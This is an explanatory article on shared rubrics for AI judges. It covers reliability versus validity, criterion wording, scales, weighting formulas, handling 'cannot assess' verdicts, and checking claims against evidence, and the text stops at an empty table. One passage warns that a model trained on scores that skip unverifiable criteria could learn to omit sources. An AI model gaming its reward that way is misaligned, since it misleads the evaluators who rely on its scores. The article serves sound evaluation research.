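# Shared evaluation standards for AI models that review other models' outputs

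## What it means for AI judges to share a standard

An AI judge is a language model, together with its instructions, that scores another model's output or gives a verdict on it. Developers use judges to compare models, select training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Several judges often evaluate the same outputs. A team may want a second opinion on each answer, or may switch to a cheaper judge halfway through a project and need the scores to stay comparable. The judges' common standard is usually a rubric, a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one. A judge's decision on a criterion (met, not met or cannot assess) is called a verdict. A shared rubric is one that several judges apply to the same outputs.

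### Judges and reviewer agents

A program can check some outputs without a judge, by comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key or running code against tests. An essay, a summary or a reply to a customer has no key, because there are too many good versions to list. Developers used to rely on people or formulas to evaluate such outputs. Paying people to read them was slow and expensive, and the readers often disagreed. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, so they undervalue a correct answer in different words.

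In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of a third method, using a strong language model in place of the human reader. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. The judge models could pick the better of two answers or score a single answer, and for some questions they also had a reference solution.

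A judge of this simple kind bases its answer only on what it receives. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function of the output under evaluation and a context, which may include a rubric, a reference answer or examples. This is enough evidence to judge whether a summary is clear, but not whether the dosage in a medical report matches current prescribing information, or whether a coding agent really changed the file it claims to have changed.

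A reviewer agent is a judge that works in several steps. It chooses a check, carries it out (by searching, opening a file or running code, for instance), adds the result to its findings, and then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, and others revise the plan as findings come in. You et al. require at least one step of what they call an agentic judge to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check, so three copies of a model that vote under different job titles do not qualify.

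### From general prompts to expert criteria

The instructions given to AI judges have become more specific since 2023. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical prompt from that year, which told the judge to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of a response and give it one overall score from 1 to 10. Two other 2023 projects made the criteria more explicit: G-Eval, a method for scoring text with GPT-4, and Prometheus, an open model trained to grade against any rubric the user supplied. By 2025, experts were writing criteria for individual questions. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade open-text legal answers,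 finds that legal benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on the same design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a language model checks the answer against it.

The word "rubric" and the main distinction between types of rubric both come from education. A holistic rubric asks for one overall score. The 2023 prompt was holistic even though it named four qualities, because the judge had to combine all four into a single number. An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each criterion. Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and they classify HealthBench as atomic. A holistic score is quicker to produce, but a 6 out of 10 doesn't show what went wrong, and two judges can give the same 6 for unrelated reasons.

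### The rubric as part of the instrument

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much a judge's score can depend on its criteria. A shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return electronics. A model answers a customer's question in fluent, friendly prose but promises 60 days. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give this answer a high score, because it addresses the question, reads well and names a period that many shops offer.

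Now suppose the same model judges the same answer under a different rubric, which requires it to compare every statement in the answer with the supplied policy and fail the answer if any statement conflicts with it. The answer gives 60 days and the policy gives 30, so the model fails the answer.

This example is only an illustration. A capable model might well catch the error under the vaguer rubric too, since "factual" should cover it, but that rubric doesn't explicitly tell the model to check. Roy and colleagues define a judge as J(p, x; r), a model J that scores a response x to a prompt p under a rubric r, so changing r creates a different evaluator. A score of 8 out of 10 is therefore incomplete without the rubric, much as a temperature is incomplete without its scale. When two teams' judges give the same answer different scores, the teams may have measured different things.

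### Text, reading and procedure

Even if both judges use the stricter rubric, they may interpret it differently. Suppose the answer also includes a promise that returns are quick and painless, which the policy does not cover. The rubric leaves room for two defensible readings: one judge may treat the unsupported promise as a conflict and fail it, while another may ignore it because nothing in the policy contradicts it.

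Human examiners have long had this trouble. Nagl cites research in which raters interpreted the same criteria differently and marked with different severity. Nagl also cites a study in which shared criteria did not make law marking consistent without moderation, the practice of having markers compare and align their marks. High-stakes examinations therefore use other checks alongside the rubric. Markers first practise on the same scripts. Organisers then mix in scripts with known scores to detect markers who are becoming harsher or more lenient. A second marker grades independently, and disputed scores are settled by a further decision, known as adjudication.

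Even a single language model can apply the same rubric inconsistently, because it interprets the rubric afresh each time and is affected by the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the criteria or the output format. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call this rubric execution drift. Their system, RULERS, fixes an interpretation in advance. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the boundaries between scores and rules for what may count as evidence, and the system reuses that package unchanged for every text. For the shop's answers, the package could state how to treat a claim that the policy does not cover. RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in most of its tests, though not on summaries when Llama models did the judging. The models were older ones (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), and the system also adjusts its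 scores to 200 human-scored examples, so the fixed interpretation explains only part of the improvement.

The remaining thing to share is the scoring procedure, which covers what material the judge sees, how many times it runs, whether it takes the criteria together or one at a time, and how its verdicts are combined into a score. A judge that never receives the return policy can't check the 60 days against it, whatever its rubric. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term *rubric interference* for a change in the verdict on one criterion when the other criteria in the same request change but the response doesn't. Two teams with identical criteria and the same model could therefore get different verdicts because one sends ten criteria in a single request and the other sends ten separate requests.

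It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three recent language models on whole rubrics and on one criterion at a time. The figures changed, but their main conclusions held either way.

### Reliability and validity

The usefulness of a judge's scores depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the scores for the same output stay the same when the judge, the run or the wording changes. Validity is how far the scores measure the quality the evaluator intended to measure. Under the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, evidence and theory must support interpreting the scores in a particular way for a proposed use. By that definition, a rubric can be valid only for particular uses. For example, scores for "helpful, factual,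 and clear" might be adequate for choosing between two writing styles but useless for deciding whether a chatbot may talk to customers about refunds.

Judges can be reliable and still be wrong. If three judges using the vaguer rubric each pass the 60-day answer in all ten runs, their agreement is perfect, but a customer who waits until day 45 still cannot return the headphones. The stricter rubric doesn't prevent this error if someone has attached an out-of-date policy that allowed 60 days, because every judge will carefully check the answer against that policy and pass it.

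*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models as judges. Using the same rubric, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human annotators, whose own scores correlated with one another at 0.967, and were about 23 points too high. The other model's correlation with the human average was somewhat better, at 0.340. The study shows that a judge can be repeatable without being accurate, but because both models are weak by current standards, it is a poor guide to the size of that gap in the judges people use now.

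Rao and Callison-Burch come closer to that. They gave identical criteria to five judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. On each of the seven datasets that mostly used graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, agreement averaged 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between judges and labels, on a scale that corrects for chance and puts perfect agreement at 1. The judges also made many of the same errors. Where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

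"Wrong" here means different from the human label. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noise in the labels, or a common tendency among the judges to mark low, could produce the pattern of agreement. The human raters also worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while on these seven datasets the judges read versions that the researchers had written. Some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from a blind spot the models share. Whatever the cause, agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right.

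Nagl contrasts two views of what a judge's verdicts should be right about. Researchers in language processing usually treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade, and test it by how often the two match. Examination law instead expects the examiner to apply a stated standard and to be able to justify the grade, and it accepts that a sound answer need not match the model solution. If most human readers overlooked the 60 days, a judge that also overlooked them would be correct on the first view and mistaken on the second. The second view seems clearly better for claims that someone can check against a document. For tone or persuasiveness, the opinions of qualified people may be the firmest standard available, and those opinions can differ widely. In a German study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. They had a model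 solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

### The order of the work

A shared standard involves six stages: write, test, run, measure, interpret, and resolve. Someone writes the criteria and decides what will count as evidence for a claim, then tests the rubric on outputs with known faults, such as the 60-day answer, before any scores count. The judges then run under the same conditions, with the same documents. The evaluator measures how often the judges agree with one another and, separately, how often they agree with qualified people.

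Those figures need interpreting before anyone acts on them. Low agreement may come from an ambiguous criterion, a judge that never received the policy, or an answer on which sensible readers differ, and each cause needs a different fix. Teams resolve the remaining disputes last, either by combining the verdicts of a panel (several judges reviewing the same output) or by adjudication. A team that starts by voting skips the stages at which it could have found the fault. For example, its three judges with the vaguer rubric would all pass the 60-day answer.

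## Choosing and writing the criteria

Whoever sets up a rubric first has to choose who will write it, then decide what each criterion covers, which verdicts a judge may give and how to combine the verdicts into a score. Researchers have tested many of these decisions since 2025, mostly on judge models that newer ones have replaced, and some of their results conflict.

### Experts as authors

For HealthBench, physicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations, on matters such as when to send someone to emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. About 85% of the criteria it applied were each written for a single conversation,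 and about 30% described something an answer should avoid.

Writing criteria takes a lot of time. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains criteria for 101 requests that call for a long research report. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second commented until the two agreed, and a third reviewed the result independently. The project took more than 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 criteria, which is over an hour per criterion when all other work on the project is included. The "experts" had a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks, and they chose topics they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists.

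Even specialists write some criteria that the literature does not support. *Position* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria on clinical matters, 881 were supported by a guideline passage, 67 concerned something the guideline did not mention, and 28 conflicted with it. The other nine concerned matters on which, according to the guideline, evidence or consensus was lacking. Where a criterion conflicts with a guideline, the physician may still be right, since guidelines can be out of date. Still, a mistake in a shared rubric affects every judge that uses it, so a second expert's time is probably best spent on the most heavily weighted criteria.

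### Models as authors

Language models can write rubrics in seconds, and these usually look sensible. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether they also work. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model writes named criteria with definitions and scales, and models then score outputs against them. The study used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on two datasets of conversational replies, one of news summaries and one of biomedical paper summaries. The models typically wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, most of which matched something in the human rubric.

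Siro and colleagues tested how reliably models apply their own criteria by having each model score the same outputs twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores agreed about three quarters of the time on conversational replies but a little under two thirds of the time on summaries. Averaged over all models and datasets, models were no more consistent with their own criteria (69% agreement) than with human criteria (71%).

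For a shared rubric, it matters more whether other models apply the criteria in the same way. Siro and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the models scored dialogue using criteria that Llama wrote, alpha was between 0.73 and 0.81, but on biomedical summaries it was between -0.04 and 0.16. Agreement on the summaries was no higher with GPT-4o's criteria, and even on a plain criterion like "accuracy" the judges agreed barely more than chance would predict.

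The source of the criteria may not explain all of this. With human-written criteria, the same models' scores for the biomedical summaries also had little or no correlation with human scores (-0.09 to 0.30, against 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue). These judges seem to have been poor at assessing biomedical summaries with either set of criteria, and current models may well do better. The safer inference is that judges given only a label such as "accuracy" have to supply the specialist knowledge themselves, so judges with different knowledge will apply different standards. A model's draft may be good enough for criteria on tone or clarity, but for specialised facts an expert should write down what a correct answer contains.

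Many teams compromise by having a person review criteria that a model has drafted. Sharma and colleagues avoided this because reviewers tend to anchor on the draft and miss what it leaves out.

### One behaviour per criterion

Suppose the shop from the previous section wants answers that are "accurate, polite and complete", and makes that a single criterion. A chatbot's answer gives the right return period in a friendly tone but forgets to say that the customer needs a receipt. One judge fails the answer because it is incomplete. Another passes it because it has two of the three qualities. The judges agree on what the answer got right and what it left out, but the shop never specified how to combine the three qualities into one verdict. If each quality had been a separate criterion, both judges would have passed the answer on accuracy and politeness and failed it on completeness.

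Autorubric (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is open-source software for running rubrics with AI judges. Its design follows three rules from educational measurement: a criterion should cover a single dimension, describe each level of performance by behaviour that a reader can observe, and match the quality the evaluator wants to measure. The software can't enforce these rules, so whoever writes the criteria has to apply them.

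Splitting criteria can also distort scores. If an author breaks politeness into a greeting, a thank-you and a friendly closing, politeness counts three times in the total unless the author lowers the weights to compensate. A rubric with many small "mentions X" items also tends to favour long answers, which have more room to mention things. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from two of the three systems tended to score somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), though some of that surely reflects real content.

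Careful wording does not remove all disagreement about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts in which physicians applied the 34 consensus criteria to models' replies. The physicians disagreed about whether the reply met the criterion in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed somewhat more on criteria that called for a value judgment, such as what is "appropriate", than on factual or procedural ones, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case and was concentrated on borderline replies. Disagreement was also more likely when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, which suggests that a rubric's author should check what the judge will be shown as well as the criteria.

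### General and task-specific wording

The shop could write a general criterion, "gives the correct return period", or one specific to a single question, "says that customers have 30 days to return electronics". A judge can apply the specific version without seeing the policy. The general version works for every product the shop sells, even after the policy changes, but only if each judge receives the current policy and finds the right line in it.

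Much of the difference between task-specific and general criteria is in who supplies the knowledge needed to apply them. The author of a task-specific criterion supplies it once for all judges, while general criteria require every judge to supply it or look it up, which is where the judges in GER-Eval diverged. Specific wording is therefore the better default when the judges are different models and the task depends on facts, although criteria for whether evidence supports a claim raise further problems, which the next section covers. General wording allows comparison across tasks, which specific wording can't. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot fails to refer emergencies needs the same criterion in hundreds of conversations. HealthBench uses both kinds, which seems right for most large evaluations.

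### Verdicts and scales

A criterion can be binary (met or not met), ordinal (several ordered levels) or nominal (unordered categories, such as "too short", "too long" and "about right"). Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three in CHARM-100, a test set of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only binary criterion. On the four ordinal criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact reference level only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On response length, the nominal criterion, it was right 81% of the time overall, but it caught only 14% of the answers that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short.

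These figures don't show that binary criteria are better. A judge has fewer ways to be wrong with two options than with five, and the set contains only one binary criterion, which may have been easier to judge. A language model also wrote the conversations and the reference labels, and a second annotation of 50 conversations matched those labels only moderately well (chance-corrected agreement of 0.69).

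Whether to allow a middle verdict, such as "partially met", is more contested. Sharma and colleagues compared three judges with human annotators using macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each type of verdict equally and equals 1 for a perfect match. With three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), the judges scored 0.53 to 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. However, some of the rise comes from the merging itself, which removes every disagreement between the two combined categories.

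*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software designs written by AI agents, found almost no such penalty. Across nine judgments of each criterion, pairs agreed 94.1% of the time on binary verdicts and 92.3% on three-way verdicts. This is agreement among judges, not with people, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The third verdict in *SLR-Eval* also differed from "partially satisfied" because it separated designs that contradict a requirement from designs that merely fail to satisfy it. A reader can usually point to a contradiction, whereas each judge has to decide how much is enough for "partially satisfied".

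*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess AI agents' use of software tools, recommends keeping three levels. When it converted verdicts of 0.5 to binary ones, the new ranking of the judges was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). But its conversion rule counted every 0.5 as correct, so the judges that gave 0.5 most often gained most. GPT-5.4, which gave it in 28.2% of its verdicts, gained 11.9 percentage points. Results can depend heavily on the rule for merging levels, so a team should write that rule down before it sees any scores. The result is weaker as an argument for three levels in general. A middle verdict seems worth having when the criterion's writer can describe in a sentence what earns it.

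For ordinal criteria and overall scores, whoever writes the criteria also has to choose a range of numbers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items, drawn from six benchmarks, on three scales: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so in principle a 4.5 out of 5 and a 9 out of 10 expressed the same opinion. They compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which falls when one group scores systematically higher or when the two groups order the items differently. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10.

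That lead is modest, and it didn't hold on every task. The 0-100 scale did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the 0-10 scale did best on open-ended chatbot answers, though each of those results rests on only 25 items. Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores with its own scores on the other scales, which matters more for shared rubrics. Agreement was about 0.94 for sentence similarity, but it averaged 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers and was 0.48 there for Mistral 7B, the weakest model. If a team converts one judge's marks out of 10 into marks out of 5 to compare them with another judge's, the converted marks may differ from those the first judge would have given out of 5.

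In a later test, finer scales (0 to 1 in decimals, or 0 to 100) instead did slightly better than coarser ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or how toxic about 500 sentences were. After conversion to a common 1-7 scale, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the finer scales and 0.55 with the coarser ones. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because the human reference was an average of 10 to 15 ratings and could be a fraction such as 4.3, which a judge limited to whole numbers could never match exactly.

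The clearest failure in their study came from a scale that ran from -3 to 3. Judges using it rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, probably because zero looks like "neutral" when it was meant to be the midpoint between harmless and severely toxic. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the error. The two studies give little reason to prefer any one range, but they support describing the levels in words and giving every judge the same scale.

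### Examples and elaboration

Authors often add examples or further explanation to a criterion to help a judge. Sharma and colleagues tested both on their expert-written criteria. Short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, slightly raised agreement with human annotators, with macro F1 on binary verdicts rising by 0.012 to 0.028 across the three research systems under evaluation. When a language model rewrote each criterion with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell sharply, from 0.760 to 0.564 on reports by Google's system and by about as much on the other two systems' reports.

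Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. That is plausible, since a reworded criterion may no longer test for what the human experts had in mind. The test involved one method of rewriting and doesn't show that every model would rewrite criteria badly, but it is a strong reason to compare a "clarified" rubric with the original before adopting it.

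The same rubric edit can also raise one judge's agreement with human raters and lower another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, edited rubrics for student essays and for responses to written instructions. Human raters had already scored the texts under the original rubrics, and only the judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (both from 2024), saw the edited versions. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends on how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order and has a maximum of 1.

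For the essays, the edits added background and three sample essays with high, medium and low scores. When both versions of the criteria were sent one at a time, the edits raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria. On word choice, for example, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's agreement on word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507. It also fell on organisation and sentence fluency, rose on two other criteria and showed no clear change on the other eight. Two teams that share a rubric but use different judges can't assume that an edit that improves agreement for one judge will also improve it for the other.

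The edits made no clear difference to either judge on the instruction-following task. Each instruction in that task had its own criteria, so the sample responses illustrated different criteria from the ones the judge was applying. In the essay test, the samples answered the same assignment as the essay under review. Examples seem to need this kind of match to help, so they are easier to supply for a general rubric that is used many times than for criteria that apply to a single output.

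Graded examples from the task itself gave a modest gain in Autorubric's chemistry test, which used 1,240 university students' answers to four exam questions, marked by human graders on 27 binary criteria. On 819 held-out verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders 78.0% of the time with no examples and 80.7% with five. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right ones became wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch used a balance of "met" and "not met" examples to avoid biasing the judge toward one verdict. Even with examples, Gemini did worse than a much smaller and older model that other researchers had trained on graded answers from the same course, which reached 86.8%. A team that already has a large stock of graded work may therefore do better to train a model on it than to use it to improve a prompt.

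More detailed instructions can also change which kind of error a judge tends to make. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their ten models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and asked whether another model's answers matched. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. But with detailed instructions, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Someone who measured only accuracy would have missed this change, which matters a lot if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

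### Weights, penalties and the total

Weights show how much each criterion matters. HealthBench's weights run from -10 to 10. *ResearchRubrics* uses -5 to 5 and describes each step in words. A 4 or 5 marks something without which a report is fundamentally flawed, and a 1 marks a pleasant extra. A negative weight penalizes a fault, such as a false statement or a digression. Penalty criteria describe the fault, so "met" means the fault is present. A judge that takes "met" as praise will misapply the penalty, so its instructions should make this explicit.

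Autorubric turns the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1 with a formula that is typical of the field:

score = (sum of verdict × weight over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A verdict counts as 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and an ordinal level counts as a fraction the author sets. Penalties reduce the numerator but not the denominator. The software raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the weight of the faults found.

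For example, a rubric might have three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, and one penalty of 2. If an output meets the first and third criteria, misses the second and triggers the penalty, its score is (3 + 1 - 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. Without the penalty it would be 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, so the penalty lowers the score as much as missing the second criterion does.

One consequence of the formula is that good points compensate for bad ones, however large the weights. An output that fails the most important criterion and meets the other two scores 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50, the same as one that meets only the most important. If that criterion is "gives the correct dosage", the two outputs should not score the same. *ResearchRubrics* labels the criteria with the largest weights mandatory, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. A weight in a sum like this can't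 make a criterion mandatory, so the evaluator has to report the mandatory criteria separately or fail any output that misses one.

The other consequence comes from the floor at zero. An output that meets only the third criterion and triggers the penalty scores -1 ÷ 6, which is raised to 0. An output that meets no criteria and triggers the penalty also scores 0, as does a blank one. This matters little when ranking good systems, but when the score is used as a training reward, a model gets no credit for small improvements below the floor.

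It is hard to say where the weights should come from. Experts usually assign them by judgment. The chemistry data came without weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch recovered them by finding the values that best reproduced the teaching assistants' total marks. For three of the four questions, the recovered weights reproduced those totals almost perfectly and clustered near whole numbers, which suggests that the assistants had added up points. Other teams could use the same calculation to learn what their human graders value in practice, provided they have both totals and verdicts on each criterion.

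### Verdicts when evidence is missing

A judge sometimes lacks the information it needs for a verdict. If it isn't given the shop's policy, it can't tell whether "60 days" is right. If it must still choose between "met" and "not met", it has to guess, and readers may mistake the guess for a finding. Autorubric therefore lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The evaluator decides in advance whether the software then skips the criterion, counts it as zero, gives partial credit or treats it as a failure.

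Suppose the judge in the example above cannot assess the second criterion, which has a weight of 2. Whether the judge skips it or scores it zero, the output earns no points for it, but skipping it lowers the maximum score from 6 to 4.

| Second criterion | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |
| Cannot assess, skipped | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
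| Cannot assess, scored zero | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Not met | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 |

Skipping the criterion gives the output without the penalty a perfect score, as if it had met the criterion. It also raises the penalty from 0.33 to 0.50, because the same 2 points come out of a smaller total. Scoring the criterion zero treats the output as if it had failed, even when the gap is in the judge's materials rather than the output.

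When a judge lacks the information to assess a criterion, the choice between skipping it and marking it "not met" should depend on why the information is missing. If the evaluator forgot to supply the policy, the evaluator should supply it and run the judge again. If a model's answer omits the source needed to check it, skipping the criterion rewards the omission, and a model trained on such scores could learn to leave sources out. The rubric should define when to use "cannot assess" and when to use "not met". Otherwise, a cautious judge will skip more criteria than a confident one and divide by a smaller total, so their scores won't be comparable even when they agree on every criterion both assessed.

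### The whole rubric or one criterion at a time

The author also has to decide whether a judge sees all the criteria at once or one at a time. Autorubric sends each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that this prevents a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the verdict on another, and that it shows which criteria are unreliable.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends putting the whole rubric in one prompt and asking for one score as the default. The report compares several ways of using a rubric on four sets of expert-graded material: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The judges were five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and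 Claude 3.5 Haiku. The single-prompt, single-score method was the simplest and usually had the smallest error. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average distance from the human score was 9.8% of the scale with the whole rubric and 23.5% with a version broken into parts.

The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the whole-rubric method with weaker judge models (an older open model called Prometheus and the small GPT-4.1 nano). It does not measure the method against the same judge scoring one criterion at a time.

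The version broken into parts also differs from what Autorubric does. OpenAI's o4-mini split the experts' rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set the weights by fitting them to 85 model-generated examples. A human reviewer read the result and changed nothing. The poor performance might come from the splitting, but it might equally come from the model-written criteria or from weights fitted to artificial examples. The wording of the criteria is a strong candidate, given what happened when a model rewrote the criteria in *ResearchRubrics*.

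Dev and colleagues ran another method that is a much closer match. For the two biology sets, where experts had already listed the items that a good response needs, the judge checked each item in a separate request and the software added up the results. On the biology questions this helped the three cheaper models and slightly hurt the two larger ones:

| Judge | Error with the whole rubric | Error with separate items |
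|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

With only 48 questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap for every model, though barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the DNA records, the separate method had the larger error for all five models. Dev and colleagues suggest that larger models can handle many criteria at once, while smaller ones have difficulty.

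The two projects also measure success differently. The RAND team measured how far the judge's total was from the experts' total. For the essays, the experts had given one overall mark, so a judge with the whole rubric had the same task as they did, while a judge scoring criteria separately had to build an overall mark from parts. Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test counted how many individual verdicts were right. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since errors on separate criteria can cancel out in the total. All of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests used separate requests, so they show that the approach works, but not that it works better than giving the judge the whole rubric at once.

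Huynh and colleagues compared asking all the questions together with asking them one at a time, using identical criteria. On the instruction-following task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when the questions came together and 0.464 when they came separately, and Llama's figures were almost the same. Both judges strongly favoured answering "yes" when they received the questions together. On the essays, GPT-4o did clearly better with separate requests on six criteria and clearly worse on four. These are 2024 models, and judges that handle long prompts better may be less affected.

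The evidence favours a separate request for each criterion when someone will act on the individual verdicts, when the judge is a small model, or when the rubric is a long list of yes-no items. If only the total matters and the human graders also gave a single overall mark, putting the whole rubric in one prompt is a reasonable place to start. It is also far cheaper, since three judges applying ten criteria need three requests per output instead of 30.

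## Criteria for evidence and claims

Many rubrics contain a criterion such as "claims are well supported". Judges often apply it differently because it does not specify what counts as a claim, where to look for evidence or how much evidence is enough.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared general criteria for arguments with more specific criteria. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, applied both kinds to 989 financial research reports written by ten AI agents. The specific criteria covered content, such as whether a report on an oil producer names comparable firms and gives comparable figures for them. The judges' verdicts on these had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The general criteria were ten rules against flawed arguments, such as overstating a cause or drawing a conclusion wider than the evidence. Kappa on these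 rules had a median of 0.16 and was at most 0.29. On the rule about whether a source is qualified for the claim it backs, one judge reported violations in 341 places and the other in 25, and they agreed on only 8.

Vague wording is probably not the only cause of the gap. Most of the violations were rare, and kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare. One judge also ran with less reasoning effort on the general rules than on the specific checks. Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

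A more repeatable approach replaces the general criterion with small steps. The judge splits the text into claims, picks out those that matter and lists the evidence offered for each. It then checks that the source exists and contains the claim, compares the claim's scope and qualifications with the source's, and looks for contradictions. Finally, it records how much of the claim the evidence supports.

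### Four questions in one criterion

A rubric first has to specify what the reviewing model is judging. "Well supported" can mean that a claim is true, that the cited source supports it, that the source is strong, or that the conclusion follows from the claims.

Suppose the manager of the shop in the earlier examples asks an AI agent whether to extend the return period for electronics from 30 to 60 days. The agent's report includes this paragraph, with its sources in brackets:

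> In a trial, headphone sales were 4% higher in stores that allowed 60 days for returns than in stores that allowed 30 (trial report). Longer return periods increase sales of electronics (trial report). Our customers have 30 days to return electronics (delivery page). A rival chain's costs rose after it made the same change (consultant's memo).

The paragraph and its sources are invented. The trial compared 40 stores that allowed 60 days with 40 similar stores that allowed 30. It lasted three months and covered only headphones. The delivery page has nothing about returns, although the shop's returns policy gives customers 30 days. The memo is confidential, so the judge can't open it.

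| Claim | Is it true? | Does the cited source support it? | How strong is the source for this claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
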